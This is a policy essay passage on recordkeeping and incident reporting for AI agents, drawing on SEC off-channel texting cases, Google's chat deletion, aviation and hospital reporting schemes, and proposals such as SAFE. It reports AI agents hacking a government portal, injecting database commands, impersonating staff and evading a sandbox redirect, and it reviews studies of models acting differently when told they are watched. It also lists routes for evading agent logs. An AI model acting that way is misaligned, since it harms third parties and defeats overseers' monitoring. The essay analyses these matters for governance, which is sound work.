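The firm probably has the most to lose from recording its internal reviews. After the €8,400 fraud, the owner, the clerk and the vendor might meet to work out what went wrong. Somebody needs to ask why the agent could edit bank details, and the person who knows the answer may be the one who allowed it. The meeting would resemble the Fed's policy discussions, where junior people react to a powerful chair, and the Fed's experience suggests that a verbatim transcript would discourage the questions the meeting needs. People might also save their frank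 comments for unrecorded conversations.

Before 1993, the Fed published a short account of each meeting without saying who had said what. The furniture maker could likewise keep the agent's log and the review's findings in full but summarise the discussion without names. Colleagues could often still guess the names, and the summary wouldn't protect the clerk if the agent's log showed who had dismissed the warnings.

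## Do recording duties push activity out of the record?

After the €8,400 fraud, the furniture maker's owner could phone the clerk and agree what to say about the dismissed warnings, and the agent's log would contain nothing about the call. This is avoidance, as distinct from guardedness, in which people keep using the recorded channel but say less there. People who avoid a record may speak freely elsewhere or arrange for no record to exist.

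Avoiding the record is harder to detect than writing blandly in it, because an investigator can notice an oddly bland instruction but may never learn that a phone call took place. A firm can also avoid records on a much larger scale than any one employee, because a single setting can delete everyone's messages.

### Bankers' text messages

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 on broker-dealers' communications covers messages on employees' own phones as well as those on the firm's email system. In December 2021, JPMorgan's broker-dealer agreed to pay $125 million for breaking the rule. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) describes staff discussing securities business from at least January 2018 to November 2020 by text, WhatsApp and personal email, none of which the firm kept. Senior supervisors sent such messages too, and nobody hid the practice inside the firm. When SEC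 staff demanded documents for other investigations, the firm often didn't search employees' phones, and it acknowledged that some evidence was permanently lost.

The SEC then charged firms in batches. According to Mondaq's *SEC Collects $390 Million In Latest Crackdown On 'Off-Channel' Communications* (2024), 16 firms settled for $1.1 billion in September 2022 and another 26 for $393 million in August 2024. The SEC announced the last batch in *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025), a week before the change of president. By November 2024, the SEC (2024) had reported over $2 billion in penalties against more than 100 firms. Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* puts the total at nearly $3.6 billion, including penalties from a parallel campaign by the futures trading regulator.

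People at JPMorgan made no secret of texting, so they seem to have done it mainly for convenience. A case against a smaller brokerage, Arete Wealth Management, looks more like concealment. In *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, Choe and Patrone (2026) explain that the SEC accuses Arete's brokers of texting to hide their sales of an oil and gas investment that turned out to be a fraud. The firm had a policy against texting. In February 2026 a federal judge let the record-keeping charges go ahead, reasoning that the brokers had texted to escape the firm's review and so presumably knew the firm would not keep the messages. The SEC still had to prove its allegations.

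The SEC has since changed its mind about the campaign, though the rule stands. The January 2025 settlements already dropped a condition that had put brokers in earlier settlements under costly extra supervision. Some of those earlier firms asked for the same terms, and the SEC refused. Three Fifth Circuit judges upheld the refusal in *Apex Clearing Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). Choe and Patrone, writing in March 2026, found no similar SEC settlements since January 2025, although FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, had fined one firm $750,000.

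In April the SEC (2026) went further and said that its 95 message cases since fiscal year 2022 had "identified no direct investor harm". Direct harm is a weak test of a record-keeping rule. If a missing message would have exposed a fraud, the harm is a failed investigation, and nobody can count the investigations that failed for that reason. In the JPMorgan case, at least, lost messages had hindered investigators.

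The SEC now plans to revise its recordkeeping rules. Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda* (2026) lists proposals to clarify which communications brokers and investment advisers must keep. On 30 November, Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* that the SEC had told the White House it could soon propose lighter duties for advisers.

### Google's 24-hour chats

Google's employees stayed on the company's own chat system, but it deleted many of their messages after a day. In 2008, when regulators were examining a planned advertising deal with Yahoo, Google told staff to think twice before writing about sensitive subjects and set its internal chat to "off the record" by default. Employees had to turn history on to keep a conversation.

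An American company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant internal chats, though no law requires it to keep every chat. Epic Games, which makes the game *Fortnite*, sued Google in August 2020 over its control of Android apps. Google told 383 employees to preserve evidence, but it left automatic deletion of chats running and let each employee decide which chats were relevant. That October, Google assured the court that it had taken appropriate steps to preserve evidence, but it did not mention chats.

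After a hearing on the missing messages, Judge James Donato in San Francisco found in March 2023 that employees had used chat for substantive business and that Google had intended to keep the messages out of litigation. In some surviving chats, people asked to turn history off before discussing a sensitive topic. Epic's lawyers also produced a 2021 chat in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked to turn off a group's history. They said he then tried to delete the request.

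Donato ordered Google to pay the other side's legal costs over the deleted chats. At the end of the trial he told the jurors that they could, but need not, infer that the chats would have hurt Google's case, which is called an adverse inference. The jury found for Epic in December 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody knows how much the inference affected their verdict.

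The Justice Department complained about the same deletions in two cases, with less success. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. He wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid a paper trail, but he imposed no sanctions because they would not have changed the result. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found Google liable over its advertising technology. She thought its conduct might well deserve sanctions but saw no need for an adverse inference, because the surviving evidence was enough.

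Google therefore lost all three cases but was sanctioned for the deletions in only one. The two later judges' decisions not to impose sanctions make sense if sanctions are meant to repair a particular trial. But that approach does little to deter deletion, because a company that deletes its messages keeps any advantage it gains in close cases and risks little in cases it would lose anyway. Still, the pressure had some effect. In February 2023, while Donato's decision was pending and the Justice Department was asking for sanctions, Google began automatically saving chats for employees under a duty to preserve evidence.

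### Ways around an agent's log

No published case appears to show a firm or employee moving an agent's work to escape a logging duty, which is unsurprising because few such duties apply yet. The table separates what has happened from what the bankers and Google suggest might happen.

| Route | Documented | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Personal agent on a work account | The products exist, and they keep their records in the employee's own account | Staff use them to escape the firm's log |
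| Zero data retention | Developers offer it, and businesses use it | Firms choose it so that no evidence exists |
| Splitting a task | People split cash deposits to avoid bank reports | Operators split agents' tasks to stay outside a duty |
| Self-hosted model | Hugging Face switched to one, for other reasons | Operators switch to escape a developer's logs |
| Deciding before instructing the agent | Google staff took sensitive topics to chats that would disappear | Managers settle matters aloud, then give the agent a bland instruction |

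Personal agents are probably the most immediate problem. *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes always-on assistants, including Anthropic's Claude Duet, launched in October 2026. These assistants run in the developer's cloud and work through a person's accounts, so giving staff a separate work phone doesn't keep work and personal use apart. If the furniture maker's clerk connected one to the purchasing mailbox to get through invoices at home, the company would have the emails the assistant sent, but the instructions, drafts, memory and approvals would be in the clerk's own account, and the company might have no right to them.

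The clerk may have nothing to hide, as was true of most of JPMorgan's staff. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own. They may mostly have wanted the credit, but hiding AI use has the same effect on the employer's records whatever the motive.

Activity that moves outside the firm's log can still leave a record. Arnold & Porter point out that Duet asks for approval before it sends a message or makes a payment, and that each approval records what the user was told and authorised. A court could order the clerk to produce that history, which may include both a supplier's invoice and a child's medical appointment, so someone who used a personal agent for privacy could end up with less of it.

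Honest and evasive firms can sign the same zero data retention contract, so the difference between them is whether they keep their own logs. Mondaq notes that many AI tools keep little data by design, for privacy and security, and that this can conflict with a duty to keep records. The preservation order against OpenAI did not cover customers with zero data retention, which gives any firm that fears lawsuits a reason to want it.

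Splitting activity into smaller parts works best against a rule with a threshold. If a law required detailed logs only for payments above €5,000, an agent could avoid them by making an €8,400 payment in two halves. Vendors might try a subtler version under the EU AI Act, which exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A vendor might sell one agent that extracts facts from CVs and another that sorts applicants by those facts, and claim that neither makes a hiring decision. That would probably fail, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. American law already addresses splitting in banking. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and add together a customer's transactions on the same day, and since 1986 it has been a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report.

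When an operator runs an open model on its own machines, the model's developer has no log of the activity, as Chan and colleagues foresaw. Hugging Face did this for good reasons unrelated to avoiding a logging duty, so outsiders can't infer much from the choice.

The hardest thing to capture is what people say to each other before one of them instructs the agent. Suppose a firm's owner tells a clerk in the corridor to pay a friend's company without checking its invoices, and the clerk types "pay approved suppliers". The agent's log would be complete, unaltered and true, but it wouldn't include the owner's order. Requiring firms to record corridor conversations as well would be intolerable, and Choe and Patrone cite observers who complained that the SEC had in effect already required this of bankers. A firm could instead require a named person to give a reason for each standing instruction.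 This wouldn't reveal the conversation, but the clerk would have to give a false reason under their own name, and might refuse.

### Recording too much

Heavy penalties for missing records can instead make firms report too much. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled banks that must report suspicious transactions and face fines if they miss money laundering. When the fines are too high, banks report transactions they barely suspect, and the authorities can no longer pick out the ones that matter. He found American data consistent with this, and suggested lower fines and a small fee for each report.

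Somebody is supposed to read every report, but not every log entry. Even so, the same thing happens once a firm screens its logs. Suppose 10 of the purchasing agent's 10,000 yearly runs go wrong, and an automatic screen flags nine of those along with 2% of the harmless ones. The firm gets about 209 flags, of which about one in 23 points to a real problem. If a cautious lawyer then has the firm screen another 90,000 trivial runs, such as sorting newsletters, it gets about 2,009 flags for the same nine problems. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 335 hours instead of 35.

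Storing the newsletter runs would cause harm mainly if they got the same attention as payments, or if a firm handed an investigator everything without a way to search it by supplier or account. A firm with something to hide might do this on purpose, and its intent would be hard to prove.

### What might work

Requiring tool providers to keep records would close several of these routes. A bank records a payment whether it comes from the firm's agent, a clerk's personal agent or a model the firm runs on its own computers, and it can add up payments that someone has split. A regulator could measure avoidance by sampling the bank's payments and checking how many have a matching entry in the operator's log. The bank still couldn't supply the forged email or the conversation in the corridor. Requiring every small web service to keep detailed records would also create many new stores of personal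 data, so the duty makes most sense for providers that move money or hold sensitive files.

The evidence on penalties is mixed. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the SEC's campaign made firms take record-keeping more seriously. But no one seems to have measured how much business bankers conducted by private text before and after the campaign. The SEC was still finding offenders in 2025, but charges can come years after the messages were sent, so this doesn't show that the fines failed.

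An adverse inference is meant to reduce the incentive to lose a record. Suppose, using invented figures, that the furniture maker claims its €8,400 from the vendor, and that a full log would prove the vendor at fault in half of such disputes.

| Vendor's position | Chance the vendor pays | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a log | 50% | €4,200 |
| Has no log, and the court ignores this | 30% | €2,520 |
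| Has no log, and the court infers the worst | 90% | €7,560 |

Without the inference, the vendor saves €1,680 per dispute by never logging, but with it, logging is clearly cheaper. Yet a vendor that has already read its log and knows it is damning would still save €840 by deleting it, so there also needs to be a penalty for deletion. The inference is also harsh on a vendor whose log showed no fault but was lost in a server failure.

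US federal courts deal with that unfairness by requiring intent. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of it. The rule also applies only to evidence that the party should have kept because it expected a lawsuit. It usually doesn't cover a vendor that turned logging off years earlier, since the log never existed. According to the official notes on the rule, breaking a separate record-keeping law doesn't necessarily mean that a party breached its duty to keep evidence for the lawsuit. A logging statute would therefore have to state what a court may infer from a missing log. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a similar rule for high-risk AI, a presumption against defendants who failed to disclose evidence, but later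 withdrew the proposal.

Narrower recording duties would give people less reason to move to unrecorded channels. The Daily Upside's *Should the SEC Ease the Communications Rule?* reports that SIFMA, a trade group for banks and brokers, wants the SEC to exempt trivial messages such as "I'm running late". That seems sensible, because someone who has to switch apps for every small remark may soon stay on the unrecorded one. SIFMA would also exempt AI-generated meeting transcripts, which is riskier, since a transcript may be the only record of why a firm told its agent to do something.

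For the furniture maker, a narrow duty could cover payments, approvals and changes to bank details, along with the text that prompted them, and exclude routine drafting. The firm would also have to give the clerk an approved agent about as convenient as a personal one, and block outside agents from the purchasing mailbox. Blocking is imperfect because some personal agents can log in with a password the user shares. These measures would mostly help with people like JPMorgan's staff, who had little to hide. If the SEC is right, the Arete brokers were texting about sales that even a narrow rule would have required them to record.

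## Does protection from punishment make operators report more?

An operator that keeps a full log can still choose not to disclose what it contains. For fifty years, aviation regulators have tried to make people more willing to come forward, partly by limiting how they punish what people report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends testing a similar idea on AI developers through pilot "safe harbours", which would give firms some legal protection if they report early and candidly.

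### The price of staying silent

Suppose the furniture maker's vendor discovers that a faulty update switched off the warning about new bank accounts, and that fraudsters took €40,000 from several customers as a result. None of the customers knows about the update. If the vendor cares only about money, it will report the fault when:

cost of reporting < chance of being found out × cost if found out

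Reporting would cost the vendor €40,000 in compensation, a €20,000 fine and €20,000 in lost business, or €80,000 altogether. If it stays silent and somebody finds out, the fine rises to €60,000 and the lost business to €100,000, for a total of €200,000. Reporting therefore saves the vendor money on average only if the chance of discovery is above 40%.

Suppose this chance is 20% when only the vendor can read its log, and 50% when customers and an auditor can too. The table shows how the vendor's choice depends on the fine for a fault it reports itself. All the figures are invented.

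| Fine if the vendor reports | Total cost of reporting | Private log (silence costs €40,000 on average) | Log others can read (silence costs €100,000 on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €60,000 | Stays silent | Reports |
| €20,000 | €80,000 | Stays silent | Reports |
| €60,000 | €120,000 | Stays silent | Stays silent |

If others can read the log, reporting a fault is worthwhile for the vendor unless the fine is the same for reported and hidden faults. Waiving the fine doesn't make reporting worthwhile while the log is private, because a vendor that paid no fine and lost no business would still owe €40,000 in compensation, as much as staying silent would cost it on average. A government could excuse part of the compensation, but the customers would then bear the loss.

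Protection from punishment is most useful for near misses, where the vendor notices the fault before any money leaves. There are no victims, so the vendor owes no compensation and the protection deprives no one of it. But outsiders have almost no chance of finding out about the fault. If the chance of discovery is 1% and discovery would cost the vendor €50,000, staying silent costs €500 on average, and a few hours of a lawyer's time could make reporting more expensive than that.

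The penalty for reporting also depends on how much a firm writes down. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need those details to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to show what the company knew.

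### Cockpit recorders

The cockpit voice recorder closely resembles a compulsory agent log because pilots can't opt out of it. US airliners have carried one since the 1960s. It records the crew's speech and other cockpit sounds on a loop, and investigators recover it after an accident.

Under US law, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, may not release the recording itself. It may publish only the parts of a written transcript that are relevant to the accident. In a lawsuit, a judge can give the parties more than this if they couldn't otherwise get a fair trial, but they must keep it confidential. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, may not use the recording to fine them or suspend their licences.

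Pilots had reason to want such limits. After an Ansett New Zealand aircraft crashed in 1995, killing four people, police went to court to get the cockpit recording for a criminal inquiry. The pilots' union fought them and lost. Prosecutors charged the captain with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2001. By then New Zealand's parliament had restricted the use of cockpit recordings in court.

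The argument returned when US regulators wanted longer cockpit recordings. Recorders kept only the last 30 minutes of sound, and later the last two hours, so they often recorded over a frightening event after the crew had landed safely. This happened in January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737. The NTSB wanted recorders to keep 25 hours. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, objected that this would intrude further on crews' privacy and make misuse more likely. In May 2024 Congress required 25-hour recorders on new airliners, and on existing ones by 2030. The same law barred the FAA and employers from using the recordings to discipline crews.

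Airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights. Aircraft recorders store measurements such as speed, height and engine settings, and software flags events such as steep descents and hard landings. The airline separates the data from the crew's names. In a typical US programme, only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot chosen by the union, can find out who was flying and ask what happened. Since 2001 an FAA rule has barred the agency from using data from approved programmes to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

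An operator could copy the gatekeeper fairly easily. At the furniture maker, software could flag every approval that took the clerk less than two seconds, and a trusted colleague could ask the clerk about it before any manager saw the clerk's name. But in a firm of sixty people, the owner would probably guess who it was.

### Why NASA receives the reports

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

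The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots and controllers were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which knew about aviation and had no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has run since 1976.

A pilot who files a report with NASA within ten days of a violation can avoid a fine or suspension. The violation must be inadvertent and must not involve a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule if it learns this from another source, such as radar. NASA removes the names before adding the report to its public database, and sends the pilot a receipt to show the FAA if necessary.

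In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes reporting to NASA that he had flown into restricted airspace. He had entered it because another transmission covered the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". He filed the report partly because NASA would protect his identity and filing gave him limited immunity. Nobody had been hurt, but another pilot could easily mishear the same phrase in worse conditions.

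Protection from punishment shields individuals more than companies. A pilot who files a report risks little, and the airline can't stop the report. An AI developer or operator that reports on itself has to consider compensation claims, lost customers and a lower share price, and a waived fine may be a small part of the potential loss.

### More reports, and perhaps more safety

The clearest evidence that protection increases reporting comes from Denmark. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers could face punishment for mistakes they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports. A new law that year made the reports confidential and stopped the authorities from punishing people for most of what was in them. Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, said it received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

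The same law that protected people who reported from punishment also made it an offence not to report, and nobody can say how much of the increase came from each change. For an AI law, the combination is probably a more useful lesson than either change alone.

NASA's system grew from about 5,000 reports a year in its early days to around 100,000 before the pandemic. Air traffic also grew, and airlines began forwarding reports from their own schemes. These changes, rather than the promise of immunity, may explain much of the increase.

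It is harder to show that more reports make flying safer, because a successful scheme raises the number of known errors. After the FAA introduced protected reporting for its own controllers, recorded cases of aircraft coming too close rose by about half between 2009 and 2010. The FAA attributed the rise to better reporting, but the Transportation Department's inspector general was less sure, because errors had also increased at centres where software had been detecting them automatically for years. Only an independent record made it possible to tell whether controllers were reporting more of their mistakes or making more of them, and a regulator comparing AI operators would need one for the same reason.

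No study has isolated the effect of protected reporting on US airline safety. An industry and government safety team estimated that the risk of death on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but aircraft, cockpit warning systems and training also improved over the period.

Reports also achieve nothing if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other around the airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years, and very close 85 times. The FAA had access to the data before the crash.

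### Hospitals and their patients

American hospitals have had a similar arrangement since the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, which compares cases from many hospitals. The analysis is then privileged, so a patient who sues generally can't obtain it. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, which remains available as evidence.

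The main objection is that an injured patient may need the analysis most. A medical record might show that a nurse gave ten times the right dose, but only the hospital's review might reveal that three other nurses had made the same mistake with the same pump. In 2004 Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see hospitals' records of harmful incidents. The family of a woman who had suffered serious brain damage later asked a Jacksonville hospital for its incident reports, and the hospital argued that the federal privilege overrode the constitutional right. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled for the family, holding that a hospital could not use the privilege to withhold reports that state law required it to keep.

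Fear may also be only part of the reason people don't report, and privilege can't address the rest. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general reported that hospital staff had failed to report 86% of the cases in which Medicare patients came to harm. Staff had not recognised most of those unreported cases as reportable. The cases dated from 2008, before the privilege was fully in operation, so they can't be used to judge whether the law worked.

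Telling victims may also cost less than lawyers expect. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. The rate of new claims fell by about a third, and the rate of lawsuits by about two-thirds. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but it did not bring the increase in lawsuits that hospitals had feared.

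The medical rule suggests a sensible way to treat records of AI agents' actions. A firm's activity log, like a medical record, should stay open to the people the firm harmed. The firm's own discussion of why it missed the problem could be privileged, as long as the facts in it are available elsewhere.

### An incomplete account and a late one

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

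Cruise met regulators the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, but those at the meetings didn't mention it. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, they meant to show a video of the crash instead of describing it, and in several meetings a poor internet connection probably kept regulators from seeing all of it. The law firm attributed the omission to bad judgment, a hostile attitude to regulators and a preoccupation with correcting news reports that blamed the taxi for the first collision, and did not find that the employees had set out to deceive anyone.

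California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle with the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

Protection from fines would hardly have changed what Cruise disclosed. The fines were tiny for a company of that size, while losing its permits stopped the business. Discovery was also close to certain, because the victim had survived and regulators could demand the full video. By the inequality above, Cruise should have told regulators everything, so its failure to do so shows that people under pressure don't always work out the consequences.

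OpenAI's disclosure to Australia was fuller but much slower. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicine when it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
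|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing "billions" of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach |

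The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* are counted from the agent's first access, on 18 June in the United States. About 55 days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

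The email described in some detail what the agent had done, including creating a test file on the server. It also said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The larger problem is that OpenAI had a record of the breach for almost eight weeks before anyone there identified it, and immunity can't help a firm report something it doesn't know about. Hoefer describes a similar delay at Anthropic, whose model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

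Fear of punishment might explain some of the 29 days, but no published evidence shows that it did. Such fear would have had some basis. After Australia's government learned of the breach, it set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

The Australian officials were cautious about disclosure too. Information Age quotes a message in which the agency's security chief said they planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. So a duty to notify the affected organisation may not be enough to inform the public, because disclosure could embarrass that organisation as well.

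By then, outsiders were finding evidence on their own. On 23 September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used a web-scanning service's public records to show, in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, that agents had tried to hack public data providers, including another Australian government website. Developers deciding whether to stay quiet should now assume a higher chance of discovery than a year earlier.

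OpenAI had published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour a week earlier. It lets any employee ask the company to investigate and disclose an incident, but technical staff make the decision, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Cases that affect a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track".

### The SAFE proposal

The most developed industry scheme is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (4 August 2026) invited comments on a draft by members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. It names NASA's reporting system as a model.

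According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report incidents in which an AI system entered someone else's system without authorisation, leaked confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. A firm would have to report an incident even if its agent believed it was in a simulation. The purchasing agent's €8,400 payment would probably not qualify, because the agent used only accounts the firm had given it.

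Axios and Cybersecurity Dive together give these deadlines:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers whose data may be exposed |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Say what it has done to fix the problem |

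If OpenAI had followed these rules and the reporting period had started on 12 August, SAFE would have received a report by 18 August, more than three weeks before Services Australia got its email. The rules would not have shortened the eight weeks before that.

Members would also have to preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. That is close to the evidence Ezell and colleagues wanted, and a common list would help investigators combine records from several firms.

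But SAFE offers no safe harbour. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a software vendor's blog post, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A firm would therefore have to keep records that an opponent could ask a court to make it hand over. Axios reports that the alliance is relying on cybersecurity's habit of sharing information about threats, and quotes an Nvidia executive who had met "very little pushback". But firms usually share information about attackers, which is much easier than admitting that their own agent was the attacker.

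SAFE also has no equivalent of NASA. The Linux Foundation says that no single vendor would control SAFE's findings, but the participants would run the scheme, and governments could only observe. Accascina worries that the lessons might not reach anyone outside the membership, and proposes keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public by default. A reader commenting on his article adds that air traffic controllers can see a stray aircraft on radar whether or not the pilot reports it, while an AI body relying on volunteers would have no similar check. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, are not members of the alliance.

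SAFE might still work well for near misses, where a report exposes a firm to few claims. For serious harm, a voluntary scheme with no protection depends on reports from the firms that have the most to lose by reporting.

### What a safe harbour should leave out

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Concealment would then cost a developer money, but only if someone noticed it.

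The argument against broad protection is that liability gives firms a reason to prevent harm. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) discusses a proposed US framework for testing frontier models before release, and treats liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor" as the backstop for the framework's other duties. A developer that could avoid liability by filing a report would have less reason to secure its test environments.

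Some critics want to go further and impose strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged this at a Senate hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He argued that hacking laws may be of limited use because they often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

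Strict liability has a mixed effect on candour. Suppose the vendor's customers know about the fault and claim their €40,000. Under an ordinary negligence rule, they have to prove carelessness. If they have a 50% chance of doing so without the vendor's internal account, a vague report costs the vendor €20,000 on average, and a frank one that admits carelessness costs €40,000. Under strict liability, the vendor pays €40,000 either way, so it gains nothing by being vague about the cause.

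But strict liability also doubles the expected compensation the vendor owes once it admits the fault. If customers would never have discovered the fault themselves, the vendor has a stronger reason to say nothing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, likewise warns that product liability for software may make it harder for companies to collect incidents. Strict liability therefore suits harms that victims notice, such as missing money, much better than harms visible only in the developer's log. Even under strict liability, claimants would need that log to prove what caused the loss, as the crash victims' lawyers did in the Tesla case.

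A safe harbour could be narrower than its critics fear. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates continually sharing safety knowledge from formally notifying an authority. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list the policy goal as one of seven dimensions on which such systems differ. A government could fully protect near-miss reports that firms share for learning. When an agent has harmed somebody, the government could require notification, reduce the fine for a prompt and complete report, and leave the victim's claim for compensation intact. On the figures above, this arrangement would persuade the vendor to report only if others could read its log.

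### Two reports that nobody required

In October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Neely (2026) writes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that the agents then looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They searched for hidden pages, tried to inject commands into its database and impersonated its staff by name. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice returned to the live one.

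Trajectory and Epoch AI published reports on the same day in November. Trajectory admitted that its oversight had a gap while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch AI proposed that evaluators obtain consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards. Epoch AI says in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that the agents accessed no private data.

Neither organization had legal protection or, by Neely's account, any duty to publish. He thinks each was open because it knew the other would publish. His explanation fits the inequality, since discovery was nearly certain and they had little to lose by reporting. He concedes that both also had reputations to protect. An evaluation firm sells its judgment about other people's safety, and Epoch depends on readers trusting its data, so they probably gained more from candour than an ordinary business would.

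Neely compares the reports to Lloyd's Register, which inspected ships for insurers long before governments regulated them. But insurers could refuse to cover an unsafe ship, while Epoch could only publish its account. Epoch could publish because it had server logs and staff who understood them. The timber supplier in the invented case had only an unpaid invoice, so the furniture maker could have said nothing about its agent without fearing a rival report.

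## Do AI systems act or reason differently when their logs are read?

The furniture maker's clerk may write a bland instruction for fear of a reprimand, but the purchasing agent has no job or reputation to lose. A log can affect an agent in only three ways: its current input may indicate that someone is recording it, its developer may have used earlier logs to reward or penalize it in training, or its training texts may have included published logs. Otherwise the agent should behave the same whether or not the firm reads its log.

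### Signs of being watched

The scaffolding writes the purchasing agent's log, so the agent has no information about the log unless a prompt, an email or a file includes it. Researchers can measure the effect of that information by running the agent with and without it and comparing the results.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among agents using GPT-5.2. In each debate, four agents read a notice about who was watching, then spent ten rounds discussing whether AI is conscious. Between the first and last rounds, the variety of words they used rose by 24–25% when the notice described people recording and evaluating the debate, by 22% when it described an automated auditor, and by 18% when it described an audience that was not monitoring them. If the notices had no effect, differences this large would arise about 3% of the time. The study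 measured only style, and an agent could use a wider vocabulary without behaving differently.

Other experiments concern testing, which differs from recording but raises a similar problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built for the study that produces a marker more often when its input looks like a test. A line stating that the scenario was a test made the marker more common, and a line stating that it was not a test almost eliminated it. One sentence can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal, but a purpose-built model can't show how often commercial models react this way.

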